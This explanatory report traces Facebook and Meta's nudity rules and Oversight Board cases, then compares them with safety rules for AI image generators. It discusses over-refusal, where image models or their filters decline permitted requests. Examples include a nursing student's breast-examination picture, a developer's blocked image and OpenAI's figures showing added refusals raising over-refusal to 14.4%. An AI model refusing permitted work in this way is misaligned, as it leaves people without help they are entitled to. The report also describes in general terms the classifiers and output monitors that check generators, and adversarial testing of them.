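# What a decade of platform nudity policy disputes predicts for generative model rules

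## How nudity rules work on platforms and in AI models

A nudity rule is a platform's or AI company's written rule about which nude or sexual images and text it forbids. Facebook has had one since it was a college photo directory, and the rule began as a nearly total ban. As its audience grew, the company loosened the ban by adding exceptions, which are published categories of permitted nudity, the news agency AP reported. It made exceptions for breastfeeding, post-mastectomy scars, childbirth, and photographs taken after gender-confirmation surgery. Facebook's owner, Meta, now applies much the same rule to Instagram.

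Companies that make generative AI (models that write text or draw pictures on request) have also written nudity rules. They decide whether their own systems will make a picture, whereas platforms judge pictures that other people made.

### One photograph on Instagram

Suppose a woman posts a photograph of her chest after a mastectomy on one side, with the nipple of her other breast visible. Meta's public policy, *Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity*, lists visible female nipples near the top as content Meta removes, except in breastfeeding or protest. Much further down, it lists nipples shown in a medical or health context, including mastectomy, as content that stays up behind a warning label. Her photograph should therefore stay up with a label.

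Besides removing or labeling images, Meta shows some only to adults, such as those of a person covered only by a digital overlay. Others, such as pictures of famine or war crimes that include nudity, are shown only to adults and behind a label. Meta applies the same standard to AI-generated images and photographs. It says it restricts nudity because some users are sensitive to it due to their culture or age, and that it removes sexual images by default to keep non-consensual and underage material from spreading.

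Reviewers work from both the public page and fuller definitions that Meta keeps confidential. Some of these definitions come out only when the Oversight Board, the outside body that reviews a selection of Meta's decisions, asks for them. In one 2026 case, the Board asked why a video counted as "near nudity" under one Meta policy but not under two others that use the same term. According to the Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026), Meta answered that all three share a baseline definition, roughly a person whose private parts show partially through or around a covering. Only the policy on sexual exploitation adds lingerie and other intimate clothing, a difference that readers couldn't infer from the words "near nude".

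Software usually checks a photograph before any person reviews it. A program called a classifier scores how likely an image or text is to belong to a category such as nudity. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), a separate system then uses the score to determine whether to delete the post, show it to fewer people, or send it to a human reviewer. Meta can therefore make enforcement stricter or looser by adjusting the score at which the second system acts, without changing the classifier.

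Meta also keeps banks of known violating images and removes anything that matches. PetaPixel's *Meta Must Do More to Stop AI-Generated Explicit Images* (2024) described two explicit AI fakes of female public figures. One was already in such a bank, and Meta removed it immediately. The other stayed on Instagram despite two user reports.

If the software can't classify the photograph confidently, it may send it to the queue of one of Meta's reviewers, who number more than 15,000 according to the company's *Detecting violations*. Meta's *How review teams work* gives adult nudity as an example of an easy call, which a reviewer can make just by looking at the post, and bullying as an example of a hard one. That is surely right for most pornography, but the mastectomy photograph is harder because the reviewer has to recognise a medical context as well as a nipple.

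Reviewers can pass a hard case to specialist policy staff, a step called escalation. Policy staff can also grant an allowance, a case-by-case permission for content that breaks the written rule. An allowance differs from an exception, which anyone can read beforehand and, in principle, rely on.

If Meta removes the photograph, the woman can appeal to Meta and then to the Oversight Board. People who want someone else's post taken down can appeal the same way. A person may not review their reports, because Meta can resolve a report automatically when its technology is able to analyse the content.

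### The Oversight Board

Meta funds the Oversight Board, which operates independently of the company. Meta chose the co-chairs and then worked with them to pick the first members. In Facebook's *Oversight Board to Start Hearing Cases* (2020), the company promised to enforce the Board's rulings on individual posts and respond publicly to its policy recommendations. The Board selects its cases from users' appeals and Meta's referrals.

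The Oversight Board's ruling on a post binds Meta unless carrying it out could violate the law (Oversight Board, 2024). Meta also extends a ruling to identical posts in the same context when it finds that feasible. The Board's recommendations to change rules are not binding, but Meta promises in *Further asked questions* to reply publicly to each one within 30 days, the same period it gave in Facebook's *Responding to the Oversight Board’s First Decisions* (2021).

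The Board's website lists 60% of its recommendations as implemented or in progress. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives a higher figure. By the end of 2025, Meta had answered 326 recommendations and committed to implement, or explore the feasibility of implementing, 80% of them. However, exploring feasibility may not lead to implementation. In *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026), Meta filed one recommendation under "assessing feasibility" and then wrote, a few lines later, that it did not believe the proposal was operationally feasible.

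That recommendation came from a case where nearly every step of the sequence failed. In September 2025 an Instagram user posted a reportedly AI-generated video of a woman adjusting her dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. Meta's detection system flagged the video the next day, two users reported it, and one of them appealed, but Meta did not send it for human review after any of these steps. The Board's account mentions no human review until the Board itself raised the video with Meta. Meta's specialists then decided that it broke no rule and limited it to adults. In June 2026 the Board overruled them and ordered the video removed as non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual or nude images, real or generated, that are made or shared without the person's consent.

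### One request to an image generator

Suppose a nursing student asks ChatGPT for a realistic picture of a woman examining her breast for lumps. The first restriction can come before the model is trained, when developers filter explicit images out of the training data, as OpenAI did for DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator. A model trained on few images of naked bodies may draw them badly or not at all, and the student gets no message explaining why.

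Developers also train the chat model that reads the student's message to decline certain requests, so it may refuse before it calls any image tool. Other checks run outside the chat model. *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, OpenAI's April 2026 safety document for an image generator, describes classifiers that assess requests before they reach the image model and refuse those that appear to break policy. A second AI model, the monitor, runs after the classifiers. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5*, from September 2026, the monitor checks all the text and images that go into the generator, then checks the finished picture before the user sees it, so the system can draw the student's picture and still withhold it.

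A request to a chatbot for text runs through a similar chain without the picture at the end.

Software developers who build on these models can adjust some settings. OpenAI's image service has a "low" moderation option, which doesn't turn moderation off. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer using that option reported that the system had still blocked an image. The error message listed the stage as "output" and the category as "sexual". The customer called it an over-refusal and said that ChatGPT handled such requests without trouble. A single complaint can't establish how common the problem is.

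The behaviour rules sit above all this. They are the documents in which an AI company sets out what its models should and should not produce, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. The Spec has a small set of hard rules that no customer can override and a larger set of defaults that customers can change. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company usually writes the Spec zero to three months ahead of what its models do, and that training can accidentally teach behaviour inconsistent with it. The Spec also describes only the model, not the whole product, so a filter could block the student's request even where the Spec would have the model help.

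### What counts as an error

Both sequences can produce two kinds of error. A platform makes a wrongful removal when it takes down content that its own rules permit, such as the mastectomy photograph. The AI counterpart is over-refusal, in which a model or its filter declines a request that its own rules permit. The second kind of error is a missed violation, which is forbidden content that a platform leaves up or a model produces.

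Raising a classifier's removal threshold reduces wrongful removals but lets more violations through. As an invented example, suppose 100 of 10,000 photographs break the rule. If the platform removes everything that scores above 0.5, it might catch 90 violations and wrongly remove 60 permitted photographs. If it raises the threshold to 0.9, it might wrongly remove only 7 photographs but catch just 60 violations. With the same classifier, the higher threshold leads to 53 fewer wrongful removals and 30 more missed violations. Whether that is an improvement depends on what those 30 photographs show.

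In 2025, Meta accepted that it would miss more violating content in exchange for fewer mistaken removals. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced in *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* (2025) that filters would need much higher confidence before removing content, and said Meta would "catch less bad stuff" as a result. Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. By the end of March, mistakes in the United States had halved, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025).

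Meta tracks missed violations through prevalence, its estimate of the share of content views that go to violating material. Prevalence held steady for most kinds of content, but for violent and graphic content on Facebook it rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed part of that rise to its effort to reduce enforcement mistakes.

OpenAI has published a cleaner measurement, because it tested its 4o image generator with and without an extra layer of safeguards. The test used thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to get around the system's safeguards. Converted to error rates, the scores in OpenAI (2025) show that adding the chat model's own refusals to checks on the prompt and output reduced forbidden output from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised over-refusal from 5.9% to 14.4%. These were adversarial conversations covering all of OpenAI's image policies, so ordinary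 users asking for ordinary pictures should meet far fewer refusals. The test is therefore mainly useful for showing the direction of the trade-off.

A better classifier can catch more violations while making fewer mistakes, at least for a while. Meta is moving enforcement to large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta reported that a system for detecting sexual solicitation caught more than twice as many violations as human reviewers did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) also credits language models for a fall in the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook, from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026.

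Those numbers come from Meta and describe its own project. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, mentioned critics inside Meta who said that the new models were blocking harmless content and that the company lacked adequate measures of performance. Meta rejects this. Even if Meta is right, someone still has to choose a threshold for the new classifier, and that choice still trades missed violations against wrongful removals, though with fewer errors overall.

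Tightening the written rule, rather than the threshold, has a similar drawback. In the 2026 video case, Meta resisted the recommendation to treat AI-generated sexualised impersonation of a real person as a sign that the person had not consented. Meta objected that this could remove images that people willingly share of themselves. A stricter rule can also make error figures misleading, because a removal counts as wrongful only if the rule permits the content. If Meta abolished its mastectomy exception, every deleted mastectomy photograph would count as a correct removal, so the error figures would improve even though the women would be worse off.

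The published figures have other limits. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) introduced "enforcement precision", the percentage of removals that were correct, and put it at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By mid-2026 it was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. These figures combine all policies, from terrorism to nudity, so they don't show how often breastfeeding photographs are removed by mistake. Meta does report prevalence separately for nudity, but the way it measures prevalence changes. It attributed an apparent rise on Instagram in late 2025 to changes in how its reviewers label the samples.

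### Events from 2008 to 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2008 | Mothers protest against Facebook's removal of breastfeeding photographs |
| 2013 | Facebook clarifies that post-mastectomy photographs may stay |
| 2014 | Facebook stops removing breastfeeding photographs merely because a nipple shows |
| September 2016 | Facebook removes, then restores, the Vietnam War photograph of a naked girl fleeing napalm |
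| April 2018 | Facebook publishes much of its internal enforcement guidance |
| December 2018 | The blogging platform Tumblr bans most adult content |
| October 2020 | Facebook opens the Oversight Board to cases |
| January 2021 | The Board issues its first decisions, one of them on a breast cancer awareness post |
| January 2023 | The Board overturns the removal of two posts showing a transgender and non-binary couple bare-chested |
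| July 2024 | The Board rules on explicit AI images of two public women |
| January 2025 | Zuckerberg announces higher thresholds for automated removal |
| March 2025 | OpenAI publishes error rates for its 4o image generator |
| May 2025 | The US Take It Down Act makes publishing non-consensual intimate imagery, AI fakes included, a federal crime |
| March 2026 | Meta sets out a phased move to AI-first enforcement |
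| June 2026 | The Board orders Meta to remove the reportedly AI-generated video of a woman |

### When a pattern recurs

When an image generator refuses to draw a nursing mother, it seems to repeat the error Facebook made in 2008 when it deleted a breastfeeding photograph. The pattern has recurred only if both errors have the same cause.

An image generator may fail to produce a picture of a nursing mother because its output check relies on a proxy, an easily observed feature, such as a visible nipple, that stands in for what the rule is meant to catch, such as sexual intent. If the check blocks the picture when a nipple shows but passes the same scene with the nipple covered, it repeats the mistake platforms made. The generator may also fail because its developer filtered nearly all bare skin out of the training data. The user sees much the same result, but this cause has no counterpart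 on platforms, because they store photographs and don't have to learn to generate them. Relaxing the output check would fix the first failure but not the second.

The count must also exclude accidents. Meta's false positives more than doubled for a brief period in late 2025. Outsiders could have mistaken the increase for a stricter attitude to nudity, but Meta traced it to a bug.

Companies only sometimes release the evidence needed to tell causes apart, such as which stage blocked a request, what happens when a tester changes only one feature, and how error rates change when the company adds or removes a layer. OpenAI's two rows of figures from March 2025 provide this kind of evidence, and the word "output" in that forum user's error message provides a little more.

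## Why platform rules name body parts

Meta's reviewers mostly check photographs for a visible female nipple, genitals or an anus, and usually don't have to decide whether the picture is sexual. Meta uses the nipple as a proxy because thousands of reviewers have to apply the same rule within seconds and reach the same answer.

### One rule for thousands of reviewers

Facebook's first rules were much looser. The law professor Kate Klonick, in *The New Governors* (2018), described early reviewers who worked from about a page of examples and otherwise took down whatever felt wrong to them. That approach can work for a dozen people in one office. Klonick wrote that Facebook switched to detailed rules because the volume of posts grew, its audience became more international, and it came to rely on large teams of reviewers with little shared background.

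In legal terms, Facebook replaced a standard with a rule. A standard such as "remove indecent pictures" lets a reviewer weigh everything relevant, but two reviewers may weigh it differently. A rule such as "remove pictures showing a female nipple" takes away most of that judgement to make decisions consistent. Tarleton Gillespie, who studies how platforms govern speech, argued in *Custodians of the Internet* (2018) that a very large platform differs in kind from a small one, because nobody can consider each post the way an editor would.

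Leaked guidance fits this account. In 2012 the website Gawker published a manual for Facebook's outsourced reviewers that banned even "female nipple bulges" but allowed male nipples. The rule was crude, but two reviewers could apply it to the same photograph and reach the same decision. Five years later the Guardian reported, based on a larger leak, that reviewers often had about ten seconds to decide.

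Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing A Photo* includes a 2023 reply to the Board in which the company still cited the difficulty of defining sexualization consistently across cultures and languages in a way reviewers can apply at scale. Rules that name body parts are also easier to automate. Palmer's *Facebook and Instagram told to drop ‘discriminatory’ ban on nipples* quotes Zuckerberg as saying in 2018 that it was easier to build an AI system that detects a nipple than one that detects hate speech.

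This explains why Meta wants an easily observed feature. Whether the female nipple is a good one depends on what Meta is trying to prevent.

### Testing Meta's reasons for the ban

Meta's public reasons for its nudity rules concern sensitive viewers, minors and consent. The Oversight Board's *Gender identity and nudity*, a January 2023 decision on two Instagram posts, records further considerations, including the risk of harassment off the platform in countries where such images cause offence. Because Meta allows male nipples, these reasons have to justify removing female nipples in particular.

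Viewers' sensitivity is a real but limited reason to restrict nudity. Many people don't want to come across nudity while scrolling at work, and the Oversight Board accepted that restrictions on public nudity exist around the world. But Meta told the Board that its policy was "not ultimately based on" protecting public morals, because moral standards on nudity differ too widely. Meta's rules support this account, since they permit bare breasts in an explicitly non-binary context, which many communities would find at least as offensive. A warning screen or personal setting can also protect viewers who don't want to see a nipple while leaving the picture available to everyone else. When Meta raised user sensitivity again in a later case, a minority of the Board rejected it as grounds for restricting speech, according to the Board's *Images of Partially Nude Indigenous Women* (2025).

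Protecting minors covers two problems: a child may see the picture, or the person in it may be a child. Meta can address the first by showing the picture only to adults, as it already does with some art, provided it knows its users' ages. The ban helps with the second problem, because a reviewer with a few seconds can't reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old, and removing both is the cautious choice. But the nipple rule also removes a picture of a woman who is obviously sixty, where that caution makes no sense.

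The best argument for the ban concerns consent. A photograph seldom shows whether the person in it agreed to its posting, and someone who didn't agree may not find it for days, by which time others have copied it. If Meta removes all topless photographs of women, it removes the non-consensual ones without anyone having to identify them. Palmer reports that Monika Bickert, then Facebook's head of global policy management, gave this explanation in the same 2018 call. It also offers a reason for treating women differently, since surveys cited by a UN rapporteur found that 90% of victims were women.

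Still, a visible nipple is poor evidence about consent. When the Oversight Board judged consent in the 2025 case, it looked at whether the women faced the camera and how close the photographer stood. A nipple rule also misses non-consensual images that show less, such as the 2026 video of a woman adjusting her dress, where the issue was visible underwear. Meta has separate rules against sexual exploitation, and after the 2021 breast cancer case the Board urged the company to rely on those instead of over-enforcing the nudity rule. Meta assessed the feasibility of that recommendation, which also covered appeals to human reviewers, and declined it.

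Settling the matter would require a count of the non-consensual images that the nipple rule catches but the exploitation rules would miss. The Oversight Board asked Meta to examine this in its 2023 decision. Meta replied that its past work had repeatedly shown that allowing all nudity risked severe harm to privacy and dignity. It said the harm might be worst for women and non-binary people, and that such images can also out them. Meta may well be right, but its reply contains no figures.

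### Curved fingers, marks and a change of shape

Meta uses the same method for sexual activity. Its policy bans squeezing female breasts, and Meta defines squeezing because reviewers could disagree about when holding becomes squeezing. The picture must show "a grabbing motion with curved fingers", marks on the breast and a clear change in its shape. Meta allows squeezing in breastfeeding.

A reviewer can check each part of the rule from a still image without speculating about anyone's desires. A forearm laid across the chest is allowed because the fingers aren't curved, and a hand resting lightly is allowed because it leaves no marks. The breastfeeding exception is needed because a mother expressing milk by hand could otherwise meet every condition for a violation.

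Two of the conditions depend on the breast as much as on the hand. The same grip, with the same pressure, may visibly dent a large, soft breast but not a small, firm one, so a reviewer who applied the rule literally would remove the first picture and keep the second.

A dispute in 2020 made this problem public. Instagram repeatedly removed photographs of Nyome Nicholas-Williams, a Black plus-size model from London, sitting with her arms wrapped around her bare breasts. Nicholas-Williams and the photographer, Alexandra Cameron, campaigned against the removals, pointing out that Instagram was full of nearly naked thin white women. That October Instagram announced that it would allow people to hug, cup or hold their breasts, and told reviewers to leave a picture up when in doubt. It acknowledged that the policy had fallen short for plus-size women in particular.

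The squeezing rule doesn't mention size or race. Body shape alone could explain some of the difference in treatment, though biased reviewers or biased classifier scores could also have contributed, and we can't tell from the dispute how much each mattered. A definition based on marks and shape will always leave some doubtful cases, and Instagram's remedy was to change which decision reviewers should favor in those cases.

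### The Gender Identity and Nudity decision

The two posts that the Oversight Board considered in January 2023 came from a US couple who identify as transgender and non-binary. In the 2021 post, both are bare-chested with flesh-coloured tape over their nipples. In the 2022 post, one is clothed and the other covers their nipples with their hands. In the captions, the couple announced that one of them would soon have top surgery, which creates a flatter chest, and asked for donations because they had struggled to get insurance coverage.

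According to the Oversight Board, Meta's software rated the 2021 post unlikely to break a rule, and Meta closed the first report without review. Three users then reported the post for pornography and self-harm, and human reviewers left it up. After a fourth user report, another reviewer removed it. Software flagged the 2022 post twice, and human reviewers cleared it both times. Meta automatically closed two user reports about it. Then software flagged it a third time, and a reviewer removed it. The couple appealed both removals to Meta and lost. Meta called the removals "enforcement errors" and restored the posts only after the Board selected the cases.

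Each review of a permitted post adds to the risk of wrongful removal, because a post that is left up can be reviewed again, and it takes only one decision to remove it. If, for example, each reviewer independently had a 10% chance of wrongly removing a given picture, four reviews would carry a risk of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Anyone who dislikes a couple like this one can raise that risk by reporting their picture again.

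Meta removed both posts under its rule against sexual solicitation, not its nudity rule. The solicitation rule seems to be about a post's purpose. Its public version required an implicit offer of or request for sex, together with something sexually suggestive. But reviewers worked from a confidential document called "Known Questions", which defined both requirements by visible features. A link to a subscription site such as Patreon counted as an offer, and a bare female breast covered by hands or an object counted as a suggestive pose. A fundraiser for surgery could therefore count as sexual solicitation.

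Covering up may therefore have hurt the couple. Meta's nudity rule permits topless pictures with covered nipples, and Meta told the Board that these posts would have complied even with the nipples showing, because of their non-binary context. But the tape and hands covering them could count as half the evidence for solicitation. Meta couldn't say why its reviewers decided as they did, so this is only the most likely explanation. The company did admit that its guidance leads to mistakes. It gave the example of a model who strikes a suggestive pose and tags the photographer to give credit. Because the tag counts as an offer, Meta may remove the picture even though nobody is soliciting anything.

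The Oversight Board also examined the nudity rule, since a nudity classifier had sent at least one of the posts for review. It found that enforcing a ban on "female nipples" required reviewers to judge a person's sex from a picture, treating the person as female in some doubtful cases. Reviewers then had to judge gender identity, because Meta allowed nipples in an explicitly non-binary or female-to-male transgender context. If the picture concerned surgery, they had to work out which operation it was, whether the picture showed the chest before or after, and what scarring was visible. Meta banned images of a transgender woman's nipples after breast augmentation unless there was scarring over the nipple. For mastectomies, "scarring" included the area where breast tissue used to be, even if no scar was visible. Under these rules, Meta could allow a non-binary person's picture and remove a woman's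 picture of an identical chest.

The Board called the standard "unworkable", and it's hard to disagree. It also pointed to signs of wider error. Meta had reversed 21% of the Instagram nudity removals that users appealed in the second quarter of 2022. People presumably appeal when they think they have a case, so the error rate across all removals could be much lower. Witt, Suzor and Huggins found that up to 22% of removed Instagram images of women's bodies appeared to be false positives. However, they judged the images from outside Meta, and Suzor sits on the Board.

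The Board's members disagreed about how to fix the policy. Some wanted it to ignore sex and gender. Others agreed in principle but strongly doubted that Meta could control non-consensual images without a gendered rule. A third group thought that human rights law permits reasonable distinctions by sex and that a neutral rule might do more harm. They settled on asking Meta to define "clear, objective, rights-respecting criteria" that don't discriminate by sex or gender, after a comprehensive human rights assessment with broad outside consultation. The Board also recommended that Meta explain its solicitation terms to users and align its internal guidance with the public rule. Headlines saying that the Board had told Meta to drop the nipple ban overstated these recommendations.

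### What Meta did about it

Meta replied in March 2023 that it would implement all three recommendations "in part". It promised "focused internal human rights due diligence" instead of the comprehensive assessment, and noted, correctly, that the Board hadn't told it to allow bare female nipples. It agreed to match the internal solicitation guidance to the public rule and to work on clearer definitions, but objected that publishing too many examples would help people evade them.

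In its reply, Meta also said it had updated the nudity rule more than 13 times in five years, trying to separate medical, artistic and political nudity from the rest. It acknowledged that this work had produced the detail and lists that the Board found confusing.

Carolina Are, a platform moderation researcher, told The Art Newspaper (2023) that the response showed Meta was trying to change, but that the company still saw nudity as harmful and wanted to protect itself. Later events mostly support her. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, a tracker last updated in August 2026, lists all three recommendations as "Complete", but its definition of that word includes cases where Meta implemented only the part of a recommendation it had committed to.

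Meta's public rule still names female nipples. In May 2025 Meta changed "uncovered" to "visible". In a later revision, it limited images of nipples and genitals in the context of gender confirmation surgery to adults and put them behind a warning label. The written rule has become stricter for the couple's community since the Board ruled.

### Whose pictures a proxy gets wrong

A company picks a proxy, such as a visible nipple, because reviewers can agree on it, but they can all agree on a decision that defeats the rule's purpose. Suppose a woman posts a nonsexual topless photograph from a family beach holiday. Every reviewer will see the nipple and remove the picture. Because no exception applies, better training or software would only make the removal more certain.

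Errors of this sort fall repeatedly on the same users. The rule's writers have typical cases in mind, in which curved fingers or a Patreon link really do go with pornography. The rule then fails people who share the feature for some other reason, such as a larger body or a surgery fund, every time they post. An image generator that rejects every prompt containing the word "breast" would fail the nursing student in the same way.

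Some affected groups avoid posting messages that might be removed, so counts of wrongful removals understate the harm. ACON, an Australian HIV education group, told the Oversight Board that Meta had removed its prevention messages and workshop promotions as solicitation. ACON now words its material to avoid removal, even where other wording would reach its audience better. Joanna Williams, a researcher, interviewed a small sample of twelve sexual health organisations and reported that nine had suffered from Meta's moderation in this area.

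Others complain, and Meta sometimes writes an exception for them. With each exception, reviewers again have to make some of the judgements that the nipple rule was supposed to spare them. By the time of the 2023 decision, Meta had at least 18 internal factors for deciding how to handle a visible nipple.

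## Exceptions for breastfeeding, mastectomy and medical images

Nursing mothers were the first large group to break Facebook's nipple rule. Techdirt's *Content Moderation At Scale Is Impossible*, which draws on an episode of the radio programme *Radiolab*, describes how a team of twelve had to work out what a policy that read only "no nudity" meant. They began with genitals, added female breasts, and then had to decide how much of a breast counted as nude. They settled on the nipple and the areola, the darker skin around it, which a nursing baby usually but not always covers.

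### Breastfeeding

In 2007 Kelli Roman, a mother in California, posted a photograph of herself nursing. Facebook deleted it and answered her questions with form emails, according to ABC7 New York. She started a Facebook group called "Hey, Facebook, breastfeeding is not obscene!", which grew to more than 97,600 members. In December 2008 a member, Stephanie Muir, organised a "virtual nurse-in" in which more than 11,000 people changed their profile pictures to images of breastfeeding. About ten women also nursed their babies outside Facebook's headquarters on a Saturday, when few employees were there.

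Facebook kept its rule. Its spokesman, Barry Schnitt, said that most breastfeeding photographs complied and that the company drew the line at a visible nipple or areola. "It doesn't matter the context," he said. Schnitt accepted that nudity is often not obscene, but said Facebook couldn't practically convene a panel to decide each case. That is a reason not to judge photographs one by one, but not much of a reason to refuse a general exception for nursing, which needs no panel. The blogging network LiveJournal had already added such an exception to its own nudity ban after hearing from users and an advisory board of internet scholars.

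Facebook's rule against visible nipples produced some odd results. A photograph of a baby feeding could stay up, but Radiolab reported that Facebook removed pictures of babies who had fallen asleep after a feed, because the baby's head no longer covered the nipple.

By early 2012 Facebook was describing its rule on breastfeeding photos differently. In January it suspended Emma Kwasnica, a breastfeeding activist in Vancouver, over a photograph of her nursing her toddler, and told HuffPost that pictures with "a fully exposed breast" broke its terms. The next month mothers protested outside Facebook offices around the world, as Conley reported in *Breastfeeding Advocates Protest Facebook With Nurse-In* (2012). A company statement from that year, which Techdirt reproduces, gave "an exposed breast that is not being used for feeding" as an example of forbidden nudity. Facebook said its policy closely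 mirrored the one for broadcast television and that it limited nudity because minors used the site. In the open letters of Phipps and Sinnott (2012), Ann Sinnott, who writes about breastfeeding older children, complained that the company had objected to the nipple one year and to the unused breast the next.

It's less clear whether reviewers had changed what they did, and a mother deciding whether to post in 2013 could have found support for either version of the rule. Around the same time, Techlicious still gave the areola as the limit. The writer Soraya Chemaly, who was pressing Facebook to change its rules, also believed that a visible nipple broke them until 2014. According to Radiolab, Facebook first allowed one nipple in a nursing picture and later both, which fits the 2012 statement better.

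Facebook also had to define breastfeeding. People posted pornography that imitated nursing with someone who was clearly not an infant, so the company allowed only images of infants nursing. Reviewers then had to judge whether the child looked old enough to walk, although many children nurse long after they can. Around 2011, a reviewer found a photograph of a teenage girl breastfeeding a baby goat. Staff learned that herders in Kenya had done this for centuries to keep animals alive through droughts, and that it was not sexual. They still removed the picture and added "animals are not babies" as a note to the rule.

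Facebook made a big change to its rules on breastfeeding photos in about late May 2014 without announcing it. Digital Trends noted that the company had a policy of not announcing changes to its standards. Chemaly reported the change in HuffPost two weeks later. A spokesperson then said, in Salon's *Facebook frees the nipple, finally allows breast-feeding photos* (2014), that reviewers would look more closely at context and that a nursing mother's other breast could show "even if it is fully exposed". The mother still had to be actively breastfeeding. By then celebrities had joined the mothers under the hashtag #FreeTheNipple. Because Facebook made the change so quietly, Myers West (2017), in *Raging Against the Machine*, a study of the campaign, found it difficult to tell which of the protesters' tactics had worked, if any had.

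The new rule didn't stop Facebook from removing breastfeeding photos. Emma Bond's photograph of herself nursing her daughter, who was born twelve weeks early, drew 166,000 likes on a breastfeeding page. When people shared it on their own profiles in November, about six months after the rule changed, Facebook deleted the link after one anonymous complaint, according to Boing Boing's *Facebook still removes breastfeeding photos like this* (2014). The picture seems to have been well within the new exception.

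In March 2015 Facebook rewrote its public standards after complaints that they were unclear. The new standards always allowed breastfeeding photographs, Worland reported in *Facebook updated its community standards* (2015). In June 2017 the fact-checking site Snopes quoted the standards, under which Facebook would "always allow" photographs of women "actively engaged in breastfeeding or showing breasts with post-mastectomy scarring".

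That wording is generous by Facebook's earlier standards, but read literally, "actively engaged" excludes a mother whose baby has just let go. Feeding can also look unfamiliar. A volunteer who writes for Breastfeeding Basics received a 30-day ban over the preview picture of an article on adoptive breastfeeding. The picture showed a mother feeding her adopted child with a supplementer, a device that delivers milk at the breast.

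### Mastectomy

By 2013, the photographer David Jay had spent five years posting portraits from the SCAR Project, his series on young breast cancer survivors, and Facebook had occasionally deleted some and suspended his account. When Angelina Jolie's mastectomy was in the news that year, he reposted dozens of the portraits. Facebook removed some within days and suspended him again, according to TechCentral.ie's *Breast cancer survivors challenge Facebook nudity policy*.

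One of his readers, who had stage IV breast cancer and blogged as Scorchy Barrington, started a petition in 2013 that gathered 21,418 supporters. In it, she quoted Facebook's statement that breastfeeding was "natural and beautiful" and asked why breast cancer was then a violation. Her argument was good, and it drew largely on Facebook's own reasoning. Once a company has accepted one reason for showing a breast, it has to explain why another is less acceptable.

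Facebook replied that it had "long allowed" mastectomy photographs but sometimes removed them "by mistake" because its teams reviewed millions of items a day. After a conference call with the company, Barrington wrote in HuffPost that confusion inside Facebook was leading employees to remove pictures they should have left up. The company published a guideline under the "Warnings" tab of its Help Center, as HuffPost's *Facebook Revises Wording Of Policy On Post-Mastectomy Photos* reported.

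Even after the clarification, Facebook didn't allow fully exposed breasts, "especially those that are unaffected by surgery", according to ABC News' *Facebook Allows Mastectomy Photos, Not Nudity* (2013). Many women lose only one breast, so a photo of a woman's whole chest would still break the rule by showing her other breast. Chemaly confirms that Facebook had been removing such pictures as violations of its nudity policy. The 2014 change solved this by allowing the other breast, and the 2015 text put mastectomy scarring in the same "always allow" sentence as breastfeeding.

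That still left unclear how to treat pictures that were about breast cancer but showed no surgery. Saliou (2022), in *Meta allows more nudity in a medical context*, lists removals of prevention campaigns in 2014, 2016, 2018 and 2021. After the Oversight Board's 2021 ruling on one such post, Meta rewrote Instagram's guidelines to include "breast cancer awareness" alongside post-mastectomy images. The current rule also includes "cancer survivor tattoos". Some women have a tattoo over the scar, so a reviewer looking for scarring could easily miss it.

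### Births, examinations and surgery

Facebook took longer to make exceptions for genitals. Kim Malfacini, a Facebook policy manager, told AP that the ban on them had no exceptions "until two years ago". Reviewers had begun to see photographs and videos that women shared of their own childbirths, and Facebook decided to allow them behind a warning screen. AP interviewed her after the US midterm elections of November 2018, so the change can't be older than late 2016. The public policy text that Snopes recorded in June 2017 still banned genitals without exception.

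Meta's log of old versions of the rule shows that the public wording made exceptions for female nipples before it made any for genitals. The oldest version allows female nipples during and after birth, in breast cancer awareness, in protest and in the context of gender confirmation surgery, but allows no genitals, so it would have done little to permit an ordinary video of a birth. A later version, in place before a November 2021 revision, allows genitals in birth and in "health-related situations", with gender confirmation surgery and self-examination for cancer as examples. Meta then shortened "genitalia self-examination" to "examination", which also covers a picture of a doctor examining a patient.

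Saliou dates another revision to 13 June 2022 and describes it as accepting visible genitals and stimulated female nipples in posts about health. The allowance for nipples was probably new, unlike the one for genitals, and it matters for anyone demonstrating a breast examination. Meta's log lists what appears to be the same revision, which also contains the first published list of medical images that get a warning label: births "including both natural vaginal delivery and caesarean section", surgery and self-examination. Meta called this "not a policy change" in its note. That may be accurate, since AP had described the warning screen for births some years earlier, in which case the rule applied for years before Meta published it.

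None of this explains why Meta accepted images of gender-affirming surgery (which Meta calls "gender confirmation surgery"). AP attributes the change to a general effort to account for gender identity and self-expression, and doesn't name a particular dispute.

### From a removal to an exception

| What Facebook or Meta allowed | Trigger | Date | Condition | Next dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The feeding breast | Suspensions of nursing mothers and worldwide protests | About 2012 | The other breast stays covered | The other breast |
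| Both breasts while nursing | Years of campaigning | May 2014 | The mother is actively nursing | Bond's photograph; the supplementer |
| Mastectomy scars | Barrington's petition | June 2013 | No fully exposed breast, especially a healthy one | Women who had lost only one breast |
| Mastectomy scars with the other breast showing | The same campaigns | May 2014 | The picture shows a mastectomy | Cancer awareness posts and advertisements |
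| Childbirth, including genitals | Reviewers saw women's own posts | Late 2016 at the earliest | Warning screen | Probably caesareans, which Meta later named |
| Genital self-examination | No known dispute | In the public rule by November 2021 | Health context, later a label | Probably examination by someone else |
| Gender-affirming surgery | No known dispute | Nipples by early 2021, genitals by November 2021 | Health context, later a label, then adults only | The couple's surgery fundraiser |

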